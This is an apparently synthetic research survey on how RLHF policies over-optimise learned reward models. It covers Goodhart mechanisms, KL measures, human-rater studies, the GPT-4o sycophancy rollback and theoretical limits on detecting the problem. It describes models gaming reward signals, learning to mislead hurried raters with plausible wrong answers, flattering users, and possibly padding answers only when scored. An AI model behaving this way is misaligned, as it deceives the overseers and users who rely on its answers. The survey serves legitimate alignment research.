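# Measuring reward-model over-optimisation without a gold reward

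## Reward models, over-optimisation and the missing gold reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but people can say which of two answers they prefer. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces the method's fame to the release of ChatGPT. He describes RLHF as now one of several stages in finishing a model, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

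The method depends on a learned score that stands in for human judgment. Raising the score improves the answers up to a point, after which they get worse even as the score keeps rising. A developer who watches only the score will not notice the decline.

### The training pipeline

Training starts from a language model that already follows instructions, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. Annotators read a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer. The developers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model (RM), usually another language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y.

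The standard recipe for this step is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden strength and treats an annotator's choice as a noisy reading of the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the dataset. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score does not affect the loss, and a raw score of 3.2 has no meaning alone. Comparing two reward models therefore requires a common scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting model's answers averaged zero,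 and then rescaled them.

The last step uses the reward model to get better answers from the language model, now called the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the parameters. Both methods favour whatever answers the reward model scores highly.

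### How far the policy has moved

Reinforcement learning usually includes a brake. In the notation of Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, the policy maximises its average reward-model score minus λ times its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, where λ sets the strength of the brake. For a policy π and a starting model π₀, that divergence is

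KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A value of zero means that the two models produce every answer with the same probability. If a policy produced only the answers that make up one tenth of the starting model's output, and kept their relative frequencies, its KL divergence from the starting model would be log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Practitioners say "KL distance", but as Lambert points out, it is not a distance in the mathematical sense, because swapping the two models generally changes the value.

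For best-of-n there is a shortcut. Rank all the answers the starting model might give by their score, as a fraction u between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL(best-of-n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is about 1.8 nats and for n = 1,000 about 5.9, so each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples. The formula is an upper bound, though many papers state it as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and showed that the bound is close to exact when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws. Their counterexample to equality is a model with two equally likely answers. Its true KL distance cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69 nats), yet the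 formula grows without limit as n increases. The bound is usually tight enough for long free-text answers but can be badly off for yes-or-no answers.

KL distance measures how far a policy has moved, whether or not the movement is useful. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches a far larger KL distance than best-of-n for a comparable effect, and they advise against using KL distance to compare how hard two methods have optimised.

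### Why the proxy score cannot locate the peak

The proxy reward is the score that training or selection maximises, and the gold reward is the judgment that score stands in for. The proxy-gold gap is the difference between the two for the same answers, measured on a common scale. Over-optimisation is the stage at which gold reward falls as proxy reward keeps rising.

Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, as Lambert explains. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised policy may earn high proxy scores even on prompts it was not trained on. The policy has learned to score well on the proxy in general, but the proxy is the wrong target. Lambert's examples include wordy, confident but unhelpful answers, and repeated rare tokens (word fragments) that happen to raise the score.

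The figures below are invented. They show one training run measured at six checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) and two possible gold-reward curves, either of which would be consistent with that run.

| Training step | KL distance (nats) | Proxy score | Gold score, case A | Gold score, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
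| 300 | 15 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 400 | 24 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 35 | 1.6 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The developer should stop at step 200 in case A and step 400 in case B. By step 500 in case A, the policy is worse than the model it started from. The proxy and KL columns are the same in both cases, so a stopping rule that uses only those columns, such as "stop when the proxy flattens" or "stop at 10 nats", cannot pick the best checkpoint in both.

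Nor is a widening gap the same thing as over-optimisation. In case B the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.5 between steps 100 and 400 while the policy keeps improving. Gold falls only where the gap grows faster than the proxy score does. That happens in case A between steps 200 and 300, when the proxy gains 0.3 and the gap gains 0.4. (Gao and colleagues measured real curves that rise and fall like these, with a large reward model in the place of the human.)

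In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on a public set of comparisons after randomly swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in up to half of the pairs. When half are swapped, the labels carry no information. Wu then generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and applied best-of-n selection with each reward model. Even with the model trained on pure noise, the proxy score of the selected answers rose steadily with n. Their gold score, from a reward model trained on the unswapped labels, was no higher than that of answers picked at random. The proxy score rose because the highest of 64 scores is on average larger than the highest of 16, whatever the scores measure. In this case they partly measured length, since the noise-trained model tended to score longer answers higher.

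### Three things called "gold"

Researchers use the word "gold" for three things that can differ from one another: what people would want on reflection, the labels people give in an annotation task, and the scores of a model that imitates those labels.

The first gap is between what people want and how they label answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared overall preference scores with specific kinds of error and reports that the scores under-represent factual mistakes and inconsistency. Assertive wording also swayed the annotators' judgments of error, so a reader who would, on reflection, want the true answer may still choose the confident one.

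Wu's study includes a test of how firmly annotators hold the preferences they record. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers. In a fifth of the trials, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. They raised no objection in 91% of 200 swaps. One participant praised the substituted answer as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors. The result suggests that many of these preferences were weak, though forgetting may explain part of it, because the justification page did not show the two answers side by side. A missed swap also does not prove that the first choice was arbitrary.

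In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) connect such findings to decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding any opinion. When they removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. It is unclear which verdict is closer to people's considered view, because the filter may also have changed whose values the sample represents. They accept that annotators probably hold stable preferences where one answer is clearly better, but worry about value-laden questions and about words like "helpful", which one annotator may read as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive".

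A separate literature studies how the preferences of reward models and language-model judges differ from human labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human annotators on answers altered to show a particular bias. The models favoured vague and jargon-heavy answers much more than people did. They came closest to human preferences on structured formatting, with a mismatch of about 15%. Language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version of an answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for humans.

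In a synthetic gold setup, a fixed model stands in for the human, both labelling the training pairs and judging the result. The experiment can measure how far a proxy drifts from that model, but it cannot detect the model's own errors about human preferences because it has no human judgments to compare against. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, giving the example of labellers who pick options that only appear to match their intent.

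Fresh human ratings of a trained policy's answers show where the reward model disagrees with human labels, but not where those labels differ from what people would want on reflection. Accuracy benchmarks also compare a reward model with labels, but they use answers collected beforehand, which may differ greatly from those a policy produces late in training. Held-out evaluators, which are reward models or language-model judges not used to train the policy, only compare one model's judgements with another's. Signals read from inside the reward model have the same limitation unless researchers validate them against human judgements. To measure the gap between labels and what people want, a study has to test the labels themselves, for example by asking raters the same question twice, swapping the order of the answers, or checking facts independently.

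### Four ways a proxy fails

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) described four mechanisms by which this happens in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and Gao and colleagues applied them to reward models. Answer length illustrates most of these mechanisms.

In **regressional Goodhart**, the proxy equals the gold reward plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise that raises the score. Suppose a reward model makes small random errors on a batch of sixteen answers of similar length and quality. Part of the winner's lead probably comes from an error in its favour. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected share of a proxy lead that reflects quality is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). With equal variances,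 a two-point lead on the proxy corresponds to an expected one-point lead in gold. Under these assumptions, expected gold still rises whenever the proxy does, only more slowly, so regressional Goodhart alone cannot produce the fall in case A.

In the **extremal** case, optimisation pushes answers outside the range where the relationship learned in training holds. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training comparisons because none exceeded a page. The reward model then extends the pattern to five-page answers, where extra length adds nothing or does harm. Gao and colleagues expect this mechanism to be the main cause of the falling gold scores in their experiments, though they did not isolate it. They had also seen optimised policies produce very long answers when a short one would have been enough.

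In the **causal** case, length and quality are correlated because the amount of information in an answer affects both. Length does not itself cause quality, even within the familiar range, so a policy that lengthens its answers without adding information raises the proxy without changing quality.

**Adversarial.** An agent with its own goals exploits the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a possibly legendary story in which a colonial bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. An equivalent in training would be a policy that recognised when a reward model was scoring it and padded its answers only then. Gao and colleagues judged the models in their 2022 experiments too weak for such strategies and warned that their results might not extend to models capable of them.

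The mechanisms often occur together, and one cannot tell from an overlong answer which of them produced it. Random error appears on ordinary answers, so a test on data like the reward model's training set can estimate it. But extremal failure occurs outside that data by definition, so a reward model can pass every such test and still fail on the answers that optimisation finds.

To judge any substitute for the gold reward, we therefore need to know what assumption it rests on and what researchers checked it against. Wu's best-of-n experiment shows why both matter. It used a reward model trained on the original labels as its gold standard, which assumes that those labels were sound. But when Wu's participants judged pairs from the same dataset, they agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

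## What human raters and deployed assistants have shown

The most direct way to find over-optimisation is to train several policies to different degrees against one reward model and ask people to judge their outputs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did this with short summaries of Reddit posts.

### Summaries past the peak

The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model on paid labellers' choices between pairs of summaries. They then ran reinforcement learning against it with KL penalties of different strengths, which produced policies ranging from lightly to heavily optimised. Each point on their curve is therefore a separately trained policy, whereas a developer watching a run would see successive checkpoints of one policy.

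Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those the original posters had written, and the share of comparisons a policy won served as the gold reward. Because a reward model's scores are log-odds, the researchers could also calculate the share it predicted. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the actual share fell below the predicted share, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

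OpenAI's post announcing the work reports that the best summaries, at the peak, had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written ones. So the reward model stopped being a useful guide at about the point where it had few human examples to learn from. That fits the extremal form of Goodhart's law, but one curve on one task is weak evidence for a general stopping rule.

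Extreme over-optimisation is easy to recognise from a few samples. Stiennon and colleagues published summaries from a policy about 250 nats from its starting model, whereas the policies they adopted were 14 and 18 nats away. One summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of unrelated posts about a broken fridge and a lost job repeat the same odd phrases and misspellings, though they still convey the gist of each post.

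The curve is for an earlier version of the reward model. For the final version, the researchers added labelled comparisons of summaries from optimised policies, including more than 8,000 comparisons of two summaries from the same policy. They also tested the final reward models with best-of-n selection up to n = 2,048, but this corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 6.6 nats by the formula given earlier.

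The same study shows how a metric can lose its value as the policy improves. ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models. On summaries from the models trained with human feedback, agreement dropped to about 50%, the level expected by chance, while the learned reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time.

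Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later used openly released models and code to reproduce this work's finding that summary quality grows with model size. Human-labelled over-optimisation curves remain scarcer than synthetic ones, although the AlpacaFarm project also produced some human-labelled curves.

### The cost of watching a run this way

Stiennon and colleagues compared finished policies. To stop a run at its peak, a developer would have to repeat the measurement at checkpoint after checkpoint, and near the peak the differences are small. Suppose raters compare each checkpoint's answers with a fixed set of reference answers, and each checkpoint wins about half the time. To detect a fall of δ in the win rate between two checkpoints, the developer needs this many comparisons for each:

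n = 2 · p(1 − p) · (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ², which is about 3.92 / δ² when p = 0.5

Here p(1 − p) is the variance of a single win-or-lose result, and the 2 is there because both win rates carry sampling error. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. Detecting a 5-point fall then takes about 1,570 comparisons per checkpoint and a 2-point fall about 9,800, since halving the fall quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

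At the 2-point level, six checkpoints would need about 59,000 comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues' published dataset has 64,832, and they report that their training data took thousands of labeller hours. Harder tasks cost more. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage and paid them $1.50 to $3 per answer. At those rates, the 9,800 judgements needed for one checkpoint would take 490 hours and cost roughly $15,000 to $29,000.

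Raters can instead compare the two checkpoints directly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 2-point difference in win rate against the reference, near 50%, implies a 52–48 split between the checkpoints. Detecting that split takes about 4,900 comparisons in total, rather than 19,600 for two separate win rates. But raters find such pairs hard to judge. Even the researchers on the summarisation project agreed with one another only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same reinforcement-learning policy, compared with about 80% on the easiest pairs.

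Careless mistakes further increase the number of comparisons needed. If raters recorded the wrong choice at random in a tenth of comparisons, a true 5-point fall would look like a 4-point fall, and the requirement would rise from 1,570 comparisons per checkpoint to about 2,450. Raters' standards may also drift over a long project. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between their supervised baseline and the human-written summaries in most batches, and found that the preference rate generally remained stable.

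More comparisons reduce random error but not the mistakes that raters share. A policy trained on human approval may learn to produce exactly the answers that lead raters to make those mistakes.

### When raters approve of wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested for this on two tasks where they could check the correct answer separately. In the first, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The correct answers came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit. In the second, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for that problem (34 on average).

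The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with three rewards. For question answering, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They meant this to imitate their raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one human and another.

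Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with Python experience then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after training. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and could run the programs on tests of their own. Training barely changed how often the models were right. The raters' verdicts changed a good deal:

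| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the task-specific reading setup, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. A developer relying on the raters' approval would have reported progress in all three cases.

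By the sample-size formula above, 250 judgements per model are enough to reliably detect only changes of at least 12 or 13 points, so the approval column is weaker evidence than it looks, although judging both models on the same questions helps somewhat. The evidence for a rise in errors is stronger, because the rise appeared in 71% to 90% of individual raters, depending on the setup, and was statistically significant in all three setups, though only just in programming. The raters were still trying. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's. Most people can't read a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, so the raters probably relied on the model's argument, and the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible.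 Its incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the rater wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full test suite, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the rater's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell, so approval can understate a real improvement as well as indicate a false one. On the reading task, the models had no incentive to explain themselves well, and raters often marked their answers "unsure". Checking these programs with a method that reads a model's internal activations worked little better than chance, although the same method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

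It is much less certain how often ordinary training produces this behaviour. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that the reading setup withheld the information needed to answer. The code cut each story to a few hundred tokens before showing it to the policy. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened versions, it judged that some 86–88% no longer contained enough to settle the question. The reward models received none of the story. A policy trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, and its reward model cannot check its answers, so the policy can only learn to sound correct.

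When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the general-preference setup roughly as published, the proxy score rose and accuracy slipped, as in the original. They then used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. This time accuracy rose with the proxy score, from 49% to 72%. The original paper's first author told them that the story had been withheld deliberately, because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids, and that the published paper does not mention the restriction.

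Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether raters would have misjudged the corrected model's remaining errors. They also attribute the falling accuracy entirely to the missing text, but their own results do not support this. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the proxy rose, so something about the older model or its training must have contributed. On programming, they found a milder version of the flaw. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

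The critique weakens the claim that a standard pipeline will do this, because few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it cannot answer. It does much less to weaken the finding about raters, who had the whole passage and still approved more wrong answers after the model's training. The result is still evidence about how well human approval measures correctness, at least for hurried raters and difficult tasks.

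One of the bugs also left a pattern that a simple tally of the answer letters would have revealed. The starting model released with the original code chose answer B 88.5% of the time, and the models that Chandna and colleagues trained from it gave the same letter in about 98% of cases. A rater who sees one well-argued answer at a time cannot notice this pattern.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

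Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval can teach models to mislead people, and note that it already has in products trained on user feedback. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI released in late April 2025 and withdrew within days. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

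According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, alongside fresher data and changes to how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the thumbs data probably made matters worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

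Before release, offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of prompts) generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. No launch test measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI trusted the evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

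The A/B tests were a poor check on this particular change because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, the same kind of feedback that the company had just added to the reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on those ratings will produce more flattery, and a test that counts them will score it as an improvement. A larger test would have reduced the random error but not this bias. The testers did better, perhaps because they were comparing the model with OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. Their success is somewhat reassuring, given Wen and colleagues' warning that developers who spot-check a few answers can be fooled too. But only a few experts were uneasy, and only vaguely, and the company had no procedure for letting their concerns outweigh a good test result.

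The fault became clear only once the model was in general use. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. VentureBeat (2025) reported that OpenAI reversed the update after widespread complaints, including examples of the model supporting outright delusions. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

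OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also plans to give more weight to hands-on testing.

One weakness of the case as evidence of over-optimisation is that OpenAI worked out the cause afterwards. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and its statements do not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback and found changes that could explain the behaviour. His comparison cannot establish the cause, because OpenAI had edited the prompt as an emergency measure and the two versions would differ whatever the original cause was.

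The second weakness is that there is no gold curve. Lambert distinguishes measured over-optimisation from the looser observation that "overdoing" RLHF makes models worse, and the GPT-4o update is an example of the latter. OpenAI published no human ratings of successive checkpoints, so we cannot tell whether the model improved before it got worse or never passed a peak at all. Adding the thumbs signal changed the proxy, and a proxy that favours flattery can do harm from the first step of training. Stopping earlier would help with over-optimisation, but a bad mix of rewards would have to be changed. To tell the two problems apart, OpenAI would have had to save checkpoints from runs with and without the thumbs signal and have people rate them for sycophancy. Stiennon and colleagues made this kind of expensive measurement for summaries.

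## What theory says can be inferred without the true reward

The invented training run showed earlier that the proxy score and the KL distance are not enough to locate the peak in gold reward. A developer also has the preference data, the reward model and the policy, but even with these cannot locate it. Every method of detecting over-optimisation without gold ratings therefore needs some further assumption.

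### One proxy curve, two gold curves

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with a model that can give three answers to a prompt. The model gives the first and second answers 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 because it mixes quality with an irrelevant feature that is strong in the third answer. Weighted by how often the model gives each answer, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.88, yet the worst answer has the highest score.

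The table applies best-of-n selection to this example. The last column changes only the third answer's quality, which is set to 0.95 to represent an excellent answer.

| n | Proxy score | Gold score if the third answer is worth 0.4 | Gold score if it is worth 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.754 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 0.887 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 | 0.914 |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.936 |

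The developer should stop at n = 4 in one case and has no reason to stop in the other. The developer can distinguish the two cases only with a comparison that includes the third answer. If annotators label one pair of the model's answers to this prompt, they will miss the third answer 96% of the time. With twenty pairs, they will miss it 45% of the time.

Two gold rewards can agree on every answer the annotators compared but differ elsewhere. Any rule that estimates gold reward from the preference data, the reward model and the policy has the same inputs in both cases, so it gives the same estimate. If the policy's gold scores differ by D between the two cases, the estimate must be wrong by at least D/2 in one of them. Using accuracy benchmarks to overcome this limit requires assuming that errors on stored answers predict errors on new ones, and using ensembles requires assuming that separately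 trained models will disagree where they are wrong.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains even with infinite data. Suppose annotators compare every complete sequence of behaviour possible in an environment, and their choices have exactly the noise the Bradley-Terry model describes. Those choices then determine the reward, except for changes that affect none of the comparisons and arbitrary changes in situations that no policy can reach. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the policy stays in the same environment. If the policy moves to an environment where very different situations are reachable, there is no such guarantee, and the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

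A language model can in principle produce any string, but in practice annotators will never see an answer that the starting model gives once in a billion samples. Training can make that answer common, and the policy is then effectively in a new environment.

A correlation measured before training does not remove the difficulty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on a definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and others. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over a reference policy's behaviour, but the two can diverge by any amount elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves. If the third answer is worth 0.4, the three-answer example meets both conditions by n = 64.

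No class of imperfect proxies is safe in general. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems that Skalse, Howe and others published in 2022. They call a proxy "unhackable" if no change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. When the available policies include every small variation around some policy, as they roughly do in gradient training, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equally. For a finite set of policies, imperfect but unhackable proxies do exist, under a mild condition. The saved checkpoints of a run form a finite set, so a flawed reward model may happen to be unhackable over them, but the developer would need their gold scores to confirm it.

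### If the errors were independent noise

The regressional model described earlier makes a strong assumption, and in return it allows the developer to calculate gold reward from the proxy. A fixed share of every proxy gain is real, namely the variance of quality as a fraction of the total variance. The same share determines RM accuracy. For two randomly chosen answers, the difference in gold and the difference in proxy are jointly normal, with a correlation ρ equal to the square root of the share. The two differences have the same sign with probability

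accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

If half of the proxy gain is real, ρ = 0.707 and accuracy is 75%. An accuracy of 65% implies that about a fifth of the gain is real, and 85% implies about four fifths. A developer who trusted this model could measure accuracy once, before training, and multiply every later proxy gain by the implied fraction to estimate the real gain.

Gao and colleagues prove that the share is nearly the same when the noise has a different shape, as long as it stays within narrow limits. This model cannot produce a downturn, but their own gold curves fall, so they conclude that either the noise violates these assumptions or another mechanism is at work. A downturn in any run shows that the model does not hold for that run, but detecting one requires gold ratings.

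A developer can test part of the assumption by having raters score a random sample of the starting model's answers, then checking whether the reward model's errors look normally distributed and unrelated to quality. The test covers only answers typical of the starting model. Measured accuracy also reflects the raters' mistakes as well as the reward model's, so a perfect reward model would show 75% accuracy if a quarter of the labels were wrong.

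### Rare answers with very large errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty protects against reward-model error depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

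If the proxy score has a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average score by any amount while its KL distance stays close to zero. The proof works by moving a little probability to answers with enormous scores. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers once in a thousand draws gains more than a point on average and moves only about 0.013 nats. A policy that gives answers scoring above a million once in a million draws gains the same amount and moves only about 0.00003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with a probability of e^(−t), both policies would move about 1 nat.

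If true quality has a light tail, a policy this close to the starting model can't be much better than it. The proxy score can therefore grow without limit while true quality stays at its initial level, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. This part of the argument doesn't require error and quality to be independent, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty probably wouldn't reach them, and they note that capping the reward prevents this failure.

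They also prove that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit. The best policy under a penalty of strength λ multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(proxy/λ). When the proxy is quality plus error, this factor is the product of exp(quality/λ) and exp(error/λ). Because error and quality are independent, the error factor doesn't change the distribution of quality, so a weaker penalty always favours better answers.

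A similar result holds when one keeps only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, instead of applying a penalty. If the proxy's errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average gold reward of the remaining answers returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises related results in which optimisation helps while the goal has the heavier tail, then becomes useless and finally harmful as the error's tail gets heavier.

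Whether the reward model's error is independent of quality matters as much as the error's tails. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to every answer of middling quality, between −1 and 1. The noise has a light tail and averages zero at each level of quality, so a test for average bias at each level would find none. Yet answers scoring above 2 have an average quality of about 0.57, while those scoring above 3 average only about 0.34, because most of them are middling answers with large positive noise.

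To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would raise the average score by only about 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model, so it would be a poor way to exploit the reward model.

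If the errors are light-tailed, the downturns that Gao and colleagues observed need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that error and quality are dependent, so whatever earns an answer an undeserved score may also make it worse. They accept that a stronger search might have found heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had them.

A developer could repeat the tail test during a real run, since it needs only proxy scores. But the test measures the tail of the proxy, while the theorems concern the tail of the error. Light tails in one strongly suggest, but don't guarantee, light tails in the other. A sample of 16,000 answers also provides almost no information about answers rarer than one in 16,000, and a policy that produced only such answers would be just 9.7 nats from the starting model. Testing for independence requires gold ratings of high-scoring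 answers, which the developer lacks.

### Small average error, large loss

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* why a small average error in the reward model is not enough to avoid questions about tails. They measure the reward model's error as its mean squared error, ε², over the starting model's answers. They measure how hard a better policy is to reach with a coverage coefficient, C, which is the ratio of that policy's probability for an answer to the starting model's, averaged over the better policy's answers. If the better policy gives only the best 1% of the starting model's answers, in their original proportions, C is 100.

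Their lower bound applies to any method that selects from the starting model's answers using the reward model. For every such method there is some combination of gold reward and reward model for which the result falls short of the better policy by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.1 with C = 100 gives a shortfall of 0.25. The shortfall can exceed the typical error because that error is averaged over answers. A reward model that is wrong by a full point on 1% of answers and right on the rest has a mean squared error of just 0.01. If it overrates those answers, selection will favour them.

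For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that performance can get worse once n passes a threshold. They observed this on school-level maths problems, where accuracy first rose with n and then fell. Their alternative method stops pursuing higher scores beyond a point that the developer has to choose, so its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives an upper bound on best-of-n's shortfall that grows with the reward model's largest error instead of its average error, but nobody can measure the largest error over all possible answers.

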